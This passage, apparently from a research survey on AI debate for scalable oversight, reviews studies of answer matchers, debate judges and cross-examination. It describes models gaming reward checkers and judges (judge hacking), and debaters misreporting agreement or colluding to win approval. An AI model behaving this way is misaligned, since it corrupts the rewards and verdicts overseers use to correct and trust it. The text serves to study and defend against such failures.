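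Restoring an earlier copy is easy with a neural network but not with a person. For human debaters, *Writeup* suggests two teams of two. Suppose Alice suspects that her opponent Bob has changed a word's definition to suit the argument. Bob's partner, who has been out of the room, reads the debate up to the point where Bob used the word and answers the same question about it. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Alice's team wins the debate.

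A reader asked what happens if the two answers are identical or differ only in style. Another suggested replacing the guess with a yes-or-no question, so that Alice wins if Bob and his partner answer differently. Someone replied that a string comparison can't do the job of the guess, because if Bob says "dog" and his partner says "canine", the answers should count as the same where the difference is irrelevant and as different where it isn't. The format therefore still needs a test of whether two answers are the same, applied here to definitions, and Alice's partner carries it out.

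The guess handles some differences in style well. "Dog" and "canine" don't reveal which answer Bob adapted to the argument, so Alice's partner can only guess at random, unless one of the words is typical of Bob. But a random guess is right half the time, so a team that expects only a 20% chance of persuading the judge would improve its chances by challenging an honest definition, even if a wrong guess lost the debate. The first reader also noticed this problem. The OpenAI researchers hadn't tested the method and expected it to need more work.

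### Debaters who may change their minds

Debaters are still opponents in cross-examination, but *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has them cooperate, in a procedure modelled on mediation between people. Two models answer a multiple-choice question independently. If their answers differ, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, meaning the premise, step or subquestion behind the disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model reads the discussion and picks an answer.

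Jiang and colleagues used 620 cases from three sets of expert-level questions, keeping only those on which exactly one of the two models was right. They compared the procedure with a debate in which each model had to defend its first answer. The figures below are averages over two pairs of models, the three question sets and two judges.

| What the judge saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the question and options | 19.6% |
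| Two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| A cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

The cooperative discussion beat debate in 10 of the 12 conditions. However, the more accurate model in each pair was right in 64.6% of these cases, so a judge who always sided with that model would have done slightly better than one who read the discussions. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on a subset in which the two models were right about equally often, so that always siding with one model would be right about 50% of the time. Across the 12 conditions, judge accuracy averaged about 59% with cooperative discussion and 42% with debate, which is better evidence that the discussion itself helped.

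It is weaker evidence about judges, because the models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose their answer 605 times out of 607. The procedure therefore mostly replaces the judge's decision with the models' own. Most of its errors must then be what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which the model that was right adopts the wrong answer. GPT-4o moved from a wrong answer to the right one in 50.3% of its decisions and from the right one to a wrong one in 36.1%. On the hardest questions, drawn from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 persuaded each other to abandon correct answers so often that judges were right in only about 38% of cases, compared with 57% to 58% when judges read two independent arguments.

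Because the questions are multiple-choice, the program that runs the discussion can detect agreement by comparing two letters. With free-form answers, it would have to test after every turn whether the two answers are the same. A false match would end the discussion too soon, and a missed match would prolong it. The program could instead ask the models whether they agree, since they are best placed to interpret their own answers. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models cooperate honestly, and they didn't train them. Training with a reward that depends on the outcome may give the models an incentive to misreport whether they agree.

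### Who gains from declaring a match

Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a declared match 0. A debater that expects to win with probability *p* has an expected score of 2*p* − 1. That is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so if either debater can declare a match alone, the weaker one always will. With a 30% chance of winning, for example, it raises its expected score from −0.4 to 0 by saying that the two answers were the same. Training would then penalize hardly any bad answers.

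Requiring both debaters to consent prevents this, since one debater's gain from calling off the debate is the other's loss. But consent doesn't reliably show that their answers are the same. If a match gives each side a small bonus *t*, both prefer it when *p* is within *t*/2 of one half. With a bonus of 0.1, that means a chance of winning between 45% and 55%. Two debaters with identical answers would fall in this range if they argued equally well, but so would two with conflicting answers that the judge can't tell apart. These false matches remove the disputes in which the judge most needs help. A debater with the same answer as its rival but a more persuasive style would refuse the match and go on to win.

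Cooperation brings the opposite danger, because if a judge accepts whatever two models agree on, and both are rewarded for its approval, they gain by agreeing on any answer, right or wrong. Irving and colleagues made the debaters opponents for much the same reason. The critic in proposer-critic debate has a weaker form of this incentive. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of the solutions that the critic agrees with, right or wrong, and an honest objection to a wrong solution succeeds 70% of the time. The critic then wins more often by agreeing with the mistake. To offset this, the designer could make a successful objection worth at least 1.36 times as much as a successful agreement, since 0.95/0.7 ≈ 1.36. That would also increase the incentive to object to correct solutions, so it helps only if the judge usually rejects false objections.

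Cross-examination might produce a more honest report, although *Writeup* proposes it only for statements made during the argument. Suppose Alice and Bob answer the holiday question simultaneously, Alice with "Bali" and Bob with "Indonesia". Alice then argues well for Bali, and Bob says he meant Bali all along. Alice can ask a copy of Bob, restored to the moment just after he answered, whether a trip to Java would fit his answer. The copy hasn't seen Alice's answer, so it doesn't know whether saying yes would help or hurt Bob. If it says yes, Bob's answer was broader than Alice's, and he can't claim the two answers match.

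This catches a debater who changes his meaning later, but not one who is vague from the start. If Bob has learned that vague answers match more rivals, his copy will consistently say that Java, Bali and Sumatra all fit his answer. The judge can't rule against every vague answer, because an honest debater with limited space will give some too.

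## Can a model decide sameness as people do?

If both debaters choose their own answers, someone or something has to compare them before every debate. Training can require so many comparisons that designers would want a program or a model to make most of them. Recent language models compare short answers about as reliably as people do when the question has one clear answer. There is much less evidence about long answers, and most existing tests compare an answer with one the researchers already knew to be right. Models trained against an automatic comparison have also learned to exploit its mistakes.

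### Three ways to automate the comparison

The simplest method uses rules. A program extracts the final answer from each response, removes differences in spacing and notation, and checks whether the results are equal. For numbers, it may allow a small tolerance. For formulas, it can subtract one from the other and simplify. For example, (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are equal because their difference simplifies to 0.

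Rules can fail to match equivalent answers when one is written in a form the programmers didn't anticipate. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem. Results also depend heavily on small choices in the rules. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the programs and models that reward answers during training. In one of those studies, researchers rewrote correct answers into forms that were certain to be equivalent. Four configurations of widely used mathematical checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites.

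That study also found false matches by one checker, which accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect. If two debaters disagreed about whether a lock opens with 15,485,863 or 15,485,864, this checker would count their answers as the same.

The second method tests for mutual entailment. A language model trained for this purpose reads two statements and estimates how likely it is that the first entails the second, then does the same in the other direction. If both scores are high enough, the statements count as the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used entailment to sort many answers at once:

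1. A language model answers the same question several times.
2. The program compares each new answer, together with the question, with an answer from each existing group.
3. If the two entail each other, the new answer joins that group. If it fits no group, it starts a new one.
4. The program adds up the probability of each group and calculates the entropy of the groups.

The result, called semantic entropy, is the entropy of meanings rather than of strings. When it is high, the model's answers keep changing in meaning, so the model may be making things up. It doesn't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. For debate, the useful part is the grouping of answers by meaning, which importance sampling and an entropy bonus both need.

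Later work doesn't always use entailment for this step. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) groups answers from several models, but only for multiple-choice and mathematical questions, where a program can compare the final answers. The researchers chose these types of question for convenience and noted that a language model could compare other kinds of answers.

The third method is to ask a general language model. The prompt contains the question, both answers and a standard of sameness, and the model outputs "yes" or "no". *SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses five models to compare answers about scientific papers with reference answers. An answer counts as correct if at least three of the five accept it. The models are supposed to accept paraphrases and equivalent numbers, and to reject incomplete answers.

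Having several models vote helps less than it might seem to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If five models were each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong only 0.9% of the time. But in one study that Gupta and Joshi review, nine leading models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

### Agreement beyond chance

Counting how often a matcher (a program or model that performs the same-answer test) agrees with a person is a misleading way to test it when most pairs are the same. Suppose people consider 96% of pairs the same, as would be roughly true late in a debater's training. A matcher that always outputs "same" would agree with them 96% of the time without ever detecting a difference.

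Scott's π corrects for this. Let *A* be the share of pairs on which the person and the matcher agree, and let *s* be the share of pairs called the same, averaged over the two. If each of them called pairs the same at random with probability *s*, they would agree on a share

*E* = *s*² + (1 − *s*)²

of pairs. Scott's π is the agreement above that level, divided by the most that was possible:

π = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

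A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For the matcher that always outputs "same", *s* is the average of 0.96 and 1, or 0.98. Then *E* = 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608, and

π = (0.96 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ −0.02.

Cohen's kappa, another common measure, is nearly the same but calculates chance agreement from each rater's own share instead of the average. Cohen's kappa would be exactly 0 here.

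Agreement and π both depend on how many of the pairs are the same, as well as on how accurate the matcher is. The matcher in the earlier example misses 5% of real matches and wrongly matches 10% of the pairs that differ. If 54% of pairs are the same, it agrees with people 92.7% of the time and π is 0.85. If 96.06% are the same, agreement rises to 94.8% but π drops to 0.55, because real differences are rarer and a given number of mistakes lowers π more. If the mix of pairs shifted this way during training, a designer who looked only at π might conclude that the matcher had got worse, or from agreement alone that it had improved, even though its error rates were unchanged.

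A model can also have a high π when all its mistakes go in one direction. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three people and a language model judged whether each of 299 responses inappropriately agreed with the user. The model's kappa against the majority of the people was 0.840, which most researchers would consider good. But in all 24 disagreements, the model's label was "yes" and the majority's was "no". A same-answer test with that pattern would err only by counting different answers as the same.

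### How closely models match human decisions

Chandak and colleagues tested answer matching as a replacement for multiple-choice exams and compared it with several other ways of grading. In answer matching, one model answers a question without seeing any options, and a second model decides whether the response matches the reference answer.

The first test used the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and a rule-based program supplied the correct grades. As matchers, Qwen3, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, reached a π of 0.97, and DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion, reached 0.98. When DeepSeek v3 had to decide whether a response was right without seeing the reference answer, its π was only 0.72, far below what the much smaller Qwen3 achieved with the reference answer.

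Multiple choice did worst among the usual methods, with a π of 0.26, mainly because models could pick the right option for problems they couldn't solve without seeing the options. Asking a model to accept or reject each option separately raised π to 0.43.

But the 0.97 measures agreement with a program, and mathematical answers are easy to compare. The model also lost credit when it correctly accepted an answer that the program had wrongly rejected. The second test tells us more about whether a model agrees with people. Chandak and colleagues used GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers a wide range of academic subjects. They graded 800 responses from four leading models by hand, using web searches and calculators and spending an average of more than a minute on each.

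They then kept only the questions that both graders thought were specific enough to have a single right answer, which left 126 from GPQA-Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro. On both sets, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 agreed with a human grader almost as closely as the second human did. The larger DeepSeek and Llama models disagreed with the human graders no more than the two humans disagreed with each other. Models that graded without a reference answer did clearly worse. More than 80% of the mistakes made by the strongest of these were wrong responses marked as correct.

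The same paper also reports that changing the matcher had little effect on how the tested models ranked, and that there was no sign of matchers favouring answers from their own kind of model. That is encouraging for a designer who wants to use a copy of the debating network as the matcher, although nobody had trained those models with a reward that depended on the matcher's decision. Chandak and colleagues also stress that this level of agreement is recent, since Llama 2, released in July 2023, was a poor matcher.

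Huang and colleagues report similar figures for mathematics. They used GPT-4o to label whether responses matched reference answers, checked 1,000 of the labels against human decisions, and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.93.

Some high figures are harder to interpret. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give the same answer when a question is reworded. To check that the rewording hadn't changed the meaning, they required approval from two language models and an entailment score above 0.75 in both directions. People agreed with the result on 96.9% to 98.0% of 1,072 pairs, but Faghih and colleagues describe these as pairs that the procedure had kept. If so, the procedure had labelled all of them "same", and π would be slightly below zero, like that of the matcher that always outputs "same". The check shows that only 2% to 3% of the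 kept pairs were false matches, but not how many good paraphrases the procedure rejected or what share of the pairs that really differed it accepted.

Results are weaker when a model has to group several answers. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a vision model answers the same question about a picture five times, and a language model scores how many of the answers agree in meaning. Two experts also scored 100 of these sets of five answers, settling their differences by discussion. The model's score matched theirs exactly on 66.0% of the sets and was within one point on 91.0%. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.79.

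This is less bad than it looks, because comparing one response with the other four takes four decisions. If the model were right about each pair 90% of the time, independently, it would get all four right 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in the score, so its true accuracy per pair could be lower. But errors compound in the same way when a designer groups answers. Sorting eight answers can take 28 comparisons, and a matcher that is right about 99% of pairs would get all 28 right only 75% of the time.

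### When a model trains against the matcher

In these tests, the matcher's decisions did not affect the models that wrote the responses, but in training they do. In a common method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers questions that have reference answers, and a checker rewards each answer it accepts as a match. When the checker makes a mistake, it rewards a wrong answer or fails to reward a right one.

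Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake before training. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical datasets and tested three common rule-based checkers. When a checker accepted an answer from the strongest model tested, the answer was right more than 99% of the time. But the checkers recognised only 86% of right answers on average, 78% on the hardest dataset, and less than 60% on general science questions. They also missed more right answers from stronger models, which solved harder problems whose answers were harder to compare.

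A hybrid checker did better. It applied the rules first and used a language model only on the answers the rules rejected. When Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with it, the model averaged 57.3% on six mathematical benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when they used rules alone. Training took 25.7% longer.

To improve the hybrid, they then fine-tuned its language model to compare answers. On a fixed set of difficult pairs, it recognised 62% of the right answers, up from 49%, and made fewer mistakes among the answers it accepted. But it was a worse source of rewards: the model trained with it peaked at a score of 55.6%, below the 57.3% reached with the less accurate checker. The model being trained had found patterns that made the checker accept wrong answers, so its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. Gupta and Joshi put the start of this divergence at about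 step 450 of training.

This result is a serious problem for anyone who chooses a matcher by its test-set accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that every checker that wrote out its reasoning before deciding was easy to fool. Checkers that decided directly were much harder to fool, and when the researchers trained a model against one of them, they saw no such exploitation.

Gupta and Joshi try to explain why some mistakes do so much more damage than others. Let *f* be the rate of false matches and *m* the rate of missed matches, and let an accepted answer earn 1. A right answer then earns 1 − *m* on average and a wrong answer earns *f*. The difference between them is

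*J* = 1 − *f* − *m*.

If the mistakes are random, training usually still works as long as *J* is positive, but it is slower. On one set of 500 mathematical problems, a rule-based checker made no false matches and missed 10.4% of real ones, so *J* was about 0.90. On the same set, a language model had a false-match rate of 33.6% and missed 16.2% of real matches, so *J* was about 0.50. The language model did much worse here than in the results of Chandak and colleagues, so the error rate can depend heavily on the model and the answers it compares.

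Training can work despite a surprising amount of random error. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which reduces *J* to 0.2. The trained model still reached 72.0% on the same kind of problems, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%. At the same *J*, false matches seem to do somewhat more harm than missed ones.

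A judge's mistakes are far more dangerous if they depend on something the trained model can control, such as the format of its answer. The model may occasionally give an answer that triggers the mistake, earn a reward for it and then give such answers more often, so a low error rate at the start is no protection. In one study, five out of ten training runs collapsed because the model learned to give responses that earned the reward without answering the question. Larger judges weren't reliably harder to exploit.

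Gupta and Joshi also found only seven studies that tested defences against this kind of exploitation during training, and each used one task or a few models. The wider evidence is narrow too, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### What carries over to debate

Comparing two debaters' answers doesn't require knowing which is right. In that respect it resembles the task on which DeepSeek v3 reached 0.98, not the one on which it reached 0.72. A recent model will probably do well on answers like "stays the same" or "Bali".

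But pairs of debate answers differ from pairs that include a reference answer, which is right, short and written to be easy to compare. In a debate, both answers may be wrong, and a matcher that is good at recognising the right answer may be worse at telling two wrong answers apart. It may also treat two answers as the same because both are plausible. Models that graded without a reference answer mostly erred by accepting too many answers, so a matcher that starts judging whether answers are right instead of comparing them would probably make false matches.

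Length is a bigger obstacle. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their material to get questions with one specific answer, and they say their results don't apply to questions with several correct answers. They also recommend other methods for tasks such as summarising a text or proving a theorem. They would have discarded a question like "How could we make better use of the water?" Two answers might make a dozen claims each, and a matcher would have to decide which differences matter to the district. People comparing such answers would also disagree more often, so "as well as a person" would be a lower standard.

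A model trained against a reference answer gains only from false matches, but a debater can gain from a false match if it expects to lose the debate, or from a missed match if it expects to win. It can make a missed match more likely by wording a common answer in an unusual way. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether their matchers would wrongly accept vague answers or several answers at once, and they expected stronger matchers might be needed to prevent this.

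Debate has one protection that training against an answer key lacks, because the opponent has a reason to object when a weak answer passes as a match. But objecting helps only if the rules allow it before the pair of answers is discarded, and the opponent may also object to a genuine match.

A reward for matching would remove this protection. Some researchers have trained models this way without debate. The model answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, this can work at first even if the most common answer is usually wrong. In one study, the most common answer was right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority, so they correctly earned nothing. The rewards become less accurate once the model's answers converge. In another run, the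 share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps while the model's measured reward kept rising, and a perfect matcher wouldn't have prevented the fall.

All of these error rates come from settings other than debate. The debate experiments by Irving, Jiang, Elasky and their colleagues avoided comparing freely chosen answers, so they can't show how often a matcher would get such comparisons wrong. A designer who wants to know that rate has to check a sample of the debaters' answers by hand.

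### Auditing the matcher

A human audit should estimate false matches and missed matches separately, since they do different kinds of damage and one overall figure can hide either. It could work like this:

1. The designer draws pairs of answers from the network at its current stage of training and records the matcher's decision on each pair.
2. The designer takes one random sample from the pairs that the matcher called the same and another from those it called different.
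3. At least two people compare each pair without seeing the matcher's decision. They use the same written standard as the matcher and may answer "can't tell".
4. The designer scales up the results of each sample to all the pairs it represents. The false-match rate is the number of really different pairs that the matcher called the same, divided by the number of all really different pairs. The missed-match rate is the number of really identical pairs that it called different, divided by the number of all really identical pairs.

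The division in the last step is easy to get wrong. A matcher's false-match rate is the share of different pairs that it called the same. If 8% of the pairs it called the same turn out to differ, its false-match rate isn't necessarily 8%, because the rate also depends on how many different pairs it classified correctly. Estimating that number requires the sample of pairs it called different.

The table applies this to the matcher that makes 10% false matches and misses 5% of real ones, for 10,000 pairs early in training and 10,000 late.

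| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs called the same | 5,590 | 9,165 |
| Of these, really different | 460 (8.2%) | 39 (0.4%) |
| Pairs called different | 4,410 | 835 |
| Of these, really the same | 270 (6%) | 480 (58%) |
| "Same" pairs to check to find about ten false matches | 120 | 2,300 |

Late in training, missed matches are easy to find by checking a sample, but false matches are not. If people check 200 of the pairs that the matcher called different, they will find about 115 missed matches. If they check 200 of the pairs it called the same, they will find about one false match, and may well find none. By a standard statistical rule, finding none would show with 95% confidence only that less than about 1.5% of the pairs called the same really differ. That could still be 137 pairs. Since 355 real disputes reached debate, the matcher might be discarding up to 28% of all real disputes.

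Finding ten false matches would require checking about 2,300 pairs. At a minute per pair, which is faster than Chandak and colleagues managed with short answers, each person would need nearly 40 hours. The designer can reduce this time by checking suspicious pairs more often, such as pairs that contain different numbers or on which a second matcher disagrees. Suppose 460 pairs are suspicious and contain 30 of the 39 false matches. Each person could check all 460 and find those 30 in about eight hours. People would still have to check a random sample of the other pairs, because two matchers can make the same mistake, and the designer would have to weight the results from the two groups by group size.

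Another option is to plant pairs that are known to match or differ. The designer rewords a debater's answer to make a pair that should match, then changes one important fact to make a pair that shouldn't. This gives as many examples of each kind as the designer wants, even when real differences are rare. It can also help with answers that are hard for people to compare, because whoever made the change knows what it was. But planted differences may be more obvious than those debaters produce, so good results on them don't replace a sample of real pairs.

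The human decisions need checking too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with three people who had labelled the same texts. The models agreed more with the majority label than with individual people. According to the paper, higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accurate labels, since a majority can overrule a reasonable minority reading. In a same-answer test, a split among the people may mean that the standard is unclear. The designer should report how often people disagreed, and could send the disputed pairs of answers to debate instead of counting either decision as an error.

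A checker needs more than one audit because the model's answers change during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the trained model's own answers at the start and end of training, and testing separately whether someone can deliberately fool the checker. They cite a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. It is still uncertain whether matchers that have a reference answer deteriorate as much.

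For debate, it would be safer to audit more often than that, particularly when the share of pairs called the same rises quickly. The rise may mean that the debaters are converging, or that they have learned to write answers that match almost anything. The matcher's output looks the same either way, but a person who reads 50 of the latest matches can probably tell which is happening.

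## Can a model replace the human who judges the debate?

The judge gives a verdict after the debaters have given and argued about their answers. Training needs far more verdicts than people have time to give, and Irving and colleagues planned from the start to have a model give most of them.

Whether a model can replace the human judge depends on what "replace" means. It could mean giving the same verdicts as people, being right as often as people are, even if about different debates, or staying accurate while debaters train against it and learn what persuades it. A model that imitated people perfectly would repeat their mistakes, and a model that does well with debaters that weren't trained against it may have a weakness that those debaters never exploit.

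Researchers can measure agreement and accuracy on a fixed set of debates. They need much more computation to test whether a judge stays accurate, because they have to train debaters against it.

### Do models give the verdicts people give?

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific articles. Half of the judges had mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were sceptics. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another that it was false, over three rounds in which the judge could ask questions. The researchers then had language models judge the same claims.

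Without special instructions, the models gave the same verdict as the person in 67.9% of debates. Two fairly accurate judges will often agree simply because both are usually right. The people were right in 70.1% of debates and GPT-4o in 69.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree in

0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302 ≈ 0.58,

or 58% of debates. The actual rate is only about ten points higher. Out of 100 such debates, the figures imply roughly this breakdown:

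| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 54 | 16 |
| Person wrong | 16 | 14 |

Swapping the person for the model would therefore leave overall accuracy unchanged but reverse about one verdict in three.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o personas that copied each participant's age, gender, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. With personas, the model was right in 77% to 79% of debates but agreed with the people in only 66.1%. They would agree in about 61% if their mistakes were unrelated. The personas made the model more accurate in debates but no better at reproducing the verdict of the person it was imitating, though in consultancy they raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

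These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often two people agree after a debate on the same claim. If they also agree only two thirds of the time, the model is about as good a substitute as another person. Agreement can be higher on other tasks. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which strong models matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. However, the models also favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing.

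Matching human verdicts is a doubtful goal because manipulative rhetoric can sway them, as Liu and colleagues showed with detective stories. A model that learned to predict such verdicts would also learn to reproduce the mistakes that the rhetoric caused.

### Are models right as often as people?

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the model judges were about as accurate as the human judges, or more accurate. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. GPT-4o ended at 69.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, at 70.7%. GPT-4o with personas reached 77.3% when the debaters didn't know the judge's persona and 78.5% when they did.

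A later paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reports different results. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judges were 507 people, spread over five experiments, and eight language models. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate and chose again.

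Individual judges who answered the same question before and after the debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy. They started so low partly because the experimenters had selected about equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about the wider topic, and a false belief made the false statement more attractive. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The table compares the people with six of the models, which judged without any assigned beliefs.

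| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's accuracy improved more than any model's, but every model except the tiny Gemma still ended up far more accurate than people. The human percentages are consistent with 38 correct verdicts from 92 people at first and 53 afterward. That improvement is statistically significant, but with so few people, the final 57.6% isn't reliably better than guessing.

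The models also had much less room to improve than people did. GPT-5.2 was wrong about only 15% of the statements before the debate, so it couldn't have gained 16 points as people did. But the debate reduced its mistakes by 37%, compared with 28% for people. A high starting point doesn't explain the results for Claude Sonnet 4, though. It started at about the same level as GPT-5.2 but made 43% more mistakes after the debate, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance.

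To give the models more room to improve, the experimenters told them to hold a general belief about each topic, true in half the cases and false in the other half. This lowered their starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by about ten points and GPT-4o's by seven, while the other three large models' accuracy changed by less than two points. When Claude Sonnet 4 held a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%.

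Claude may still have been able to follow the arguments. The instructions told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and a model could comply by staying in character. A person with a false belief is different because nobody has asked them to keep it.

The two studies seem to conflict in two ways. In the first, models without personas only matched people at judging claims about COVID-19, while in the second, most beat people by more than 20 points on less familiar topics. Personas also raised the models' accuracy in the first study, but assigned beliefs lowered it to about the human level in the second.

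Prior knowledge probably explains most of the first difference. The experimenters picked the less familiar facts because most people wouldn't know them, but those facts were likely in the models' training data. The people already knew something about COVID-19, judging by their 63.2% before the debate.

The studies also differed in how closely the assigned beliefs bore on the answers. Someone who thinks that masks don't work can still judge correctly that a homemade cloth mask blocks less than a surgical one, but someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed can hardly accept that American policy restricted an existing market for them. The false belief in the second study nearly implied the wrong answer, which explains why it lowered accuracy so much, but not why personas raised accuracy by eight points in the first.

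Neither study is a good test of the situation debate was invented for, in which the judge can't know the answer. Earlier experiments created that situation by hiding a text from the judge. In the method that *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes, two debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue about it, and the judge sees only the passages they quote. Khan and colleagues used hidden texts in 2024, with judges who had to start near chance. Rahman and colleagues cite an accuracy of up to 88% for the human judges in that study. Its model judges also gained from debate.

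Hiding the text from the judge makes the job artificially easy in one respect, because a single verified quotation can settle the question. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when no information was hidden, debate was often no better than letting the judge answer directly, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability and Gemma too far below them, but the 2026 experimenters didn't vary that gap directly and call this explanation tentative.

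### When does a weak judge benefit?

Elasky and colleagues tested judges that could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. They used proposer-critic debate. Simple accuracy could have flattered a judge that accepts everything, so they measured macro-F1 instead. For each kind of solution, right and wrong, F1 is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

In the F1 score for wrong solutions, a hit is rejecting a wrong solution, a false alarm is rejecting a right one, and a miss is accepting a wrong one. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for wrong and right solutions, so a judge that never rejects anything gets zero on the wrong-solution score.

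The researchers also reviewed transcripts in which the judge gave the correct verdict and counted how often it had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
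| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

If the critic says that a program fails when the input is an empty list, a judge can check this by tracing what the program does with one. The two judges that didn't benefit from the critic tended instead to report that it disagreed and weigh its claim against the proposer's. They checked less with a critic than without one, so its presence seems to have encouraged them to stop working on the problem.

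Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough.

Debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that the better judges accepted by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed how often they rejected right ones. This is useful in training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it. In the programming tests, adding a second consultant who also argued for a solution didn't produce the same improvement, so the gain doesn't seem to come just from giving the judge more to read. But the size of the gain depends on the instructions. With a simpler prompt, the large Qwen pair improved by 7.3 points instead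 of 14.0.

In an update that adds mathematical problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a threshold of ability that a judge has to reach to benefit from debate. The threshold can't be the same unaided success rate for every kind of problem, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the grid puzzles on its own but benefited, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and didn't. A threshold fits better within programming, where the judge that benefited could solve 65% of the problems and the two that didn't could solve 59% and 52%. But three judges are too few to locate a threshold.

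Before relying on a judge, a designer could test both conditions by giving the critic and the judge solutions whose correctness is already known and examining how the judge reaches its verdicts. A good result would apply only to the models tested, since the debaters could learn the judge's weaknesses with further training.

### What happens when debaters train against the judge?

Debaters can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, which researchers call judge hacking. The model in Huang and colleagues' experiment exploited an answer checker's mistakes in the same way.

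In an invented example, a model correctly solves 750 of 1,000 problems. At first, the judge accepts 90% of the right solutions and 20% of the wrong ones, for a total of 725. The model then learns a style that makes the judge accept 98% of the right solutions and 80% of the wrong ones, for a total of 935. The reward has risen by 29%, although the model still solves only 750 problems.

Researchers can detect this if they know the right answers. One measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

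MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right solutions that the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of right solutions it rejects. The result is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the invented case, it falls from 0.68 to 0.32.

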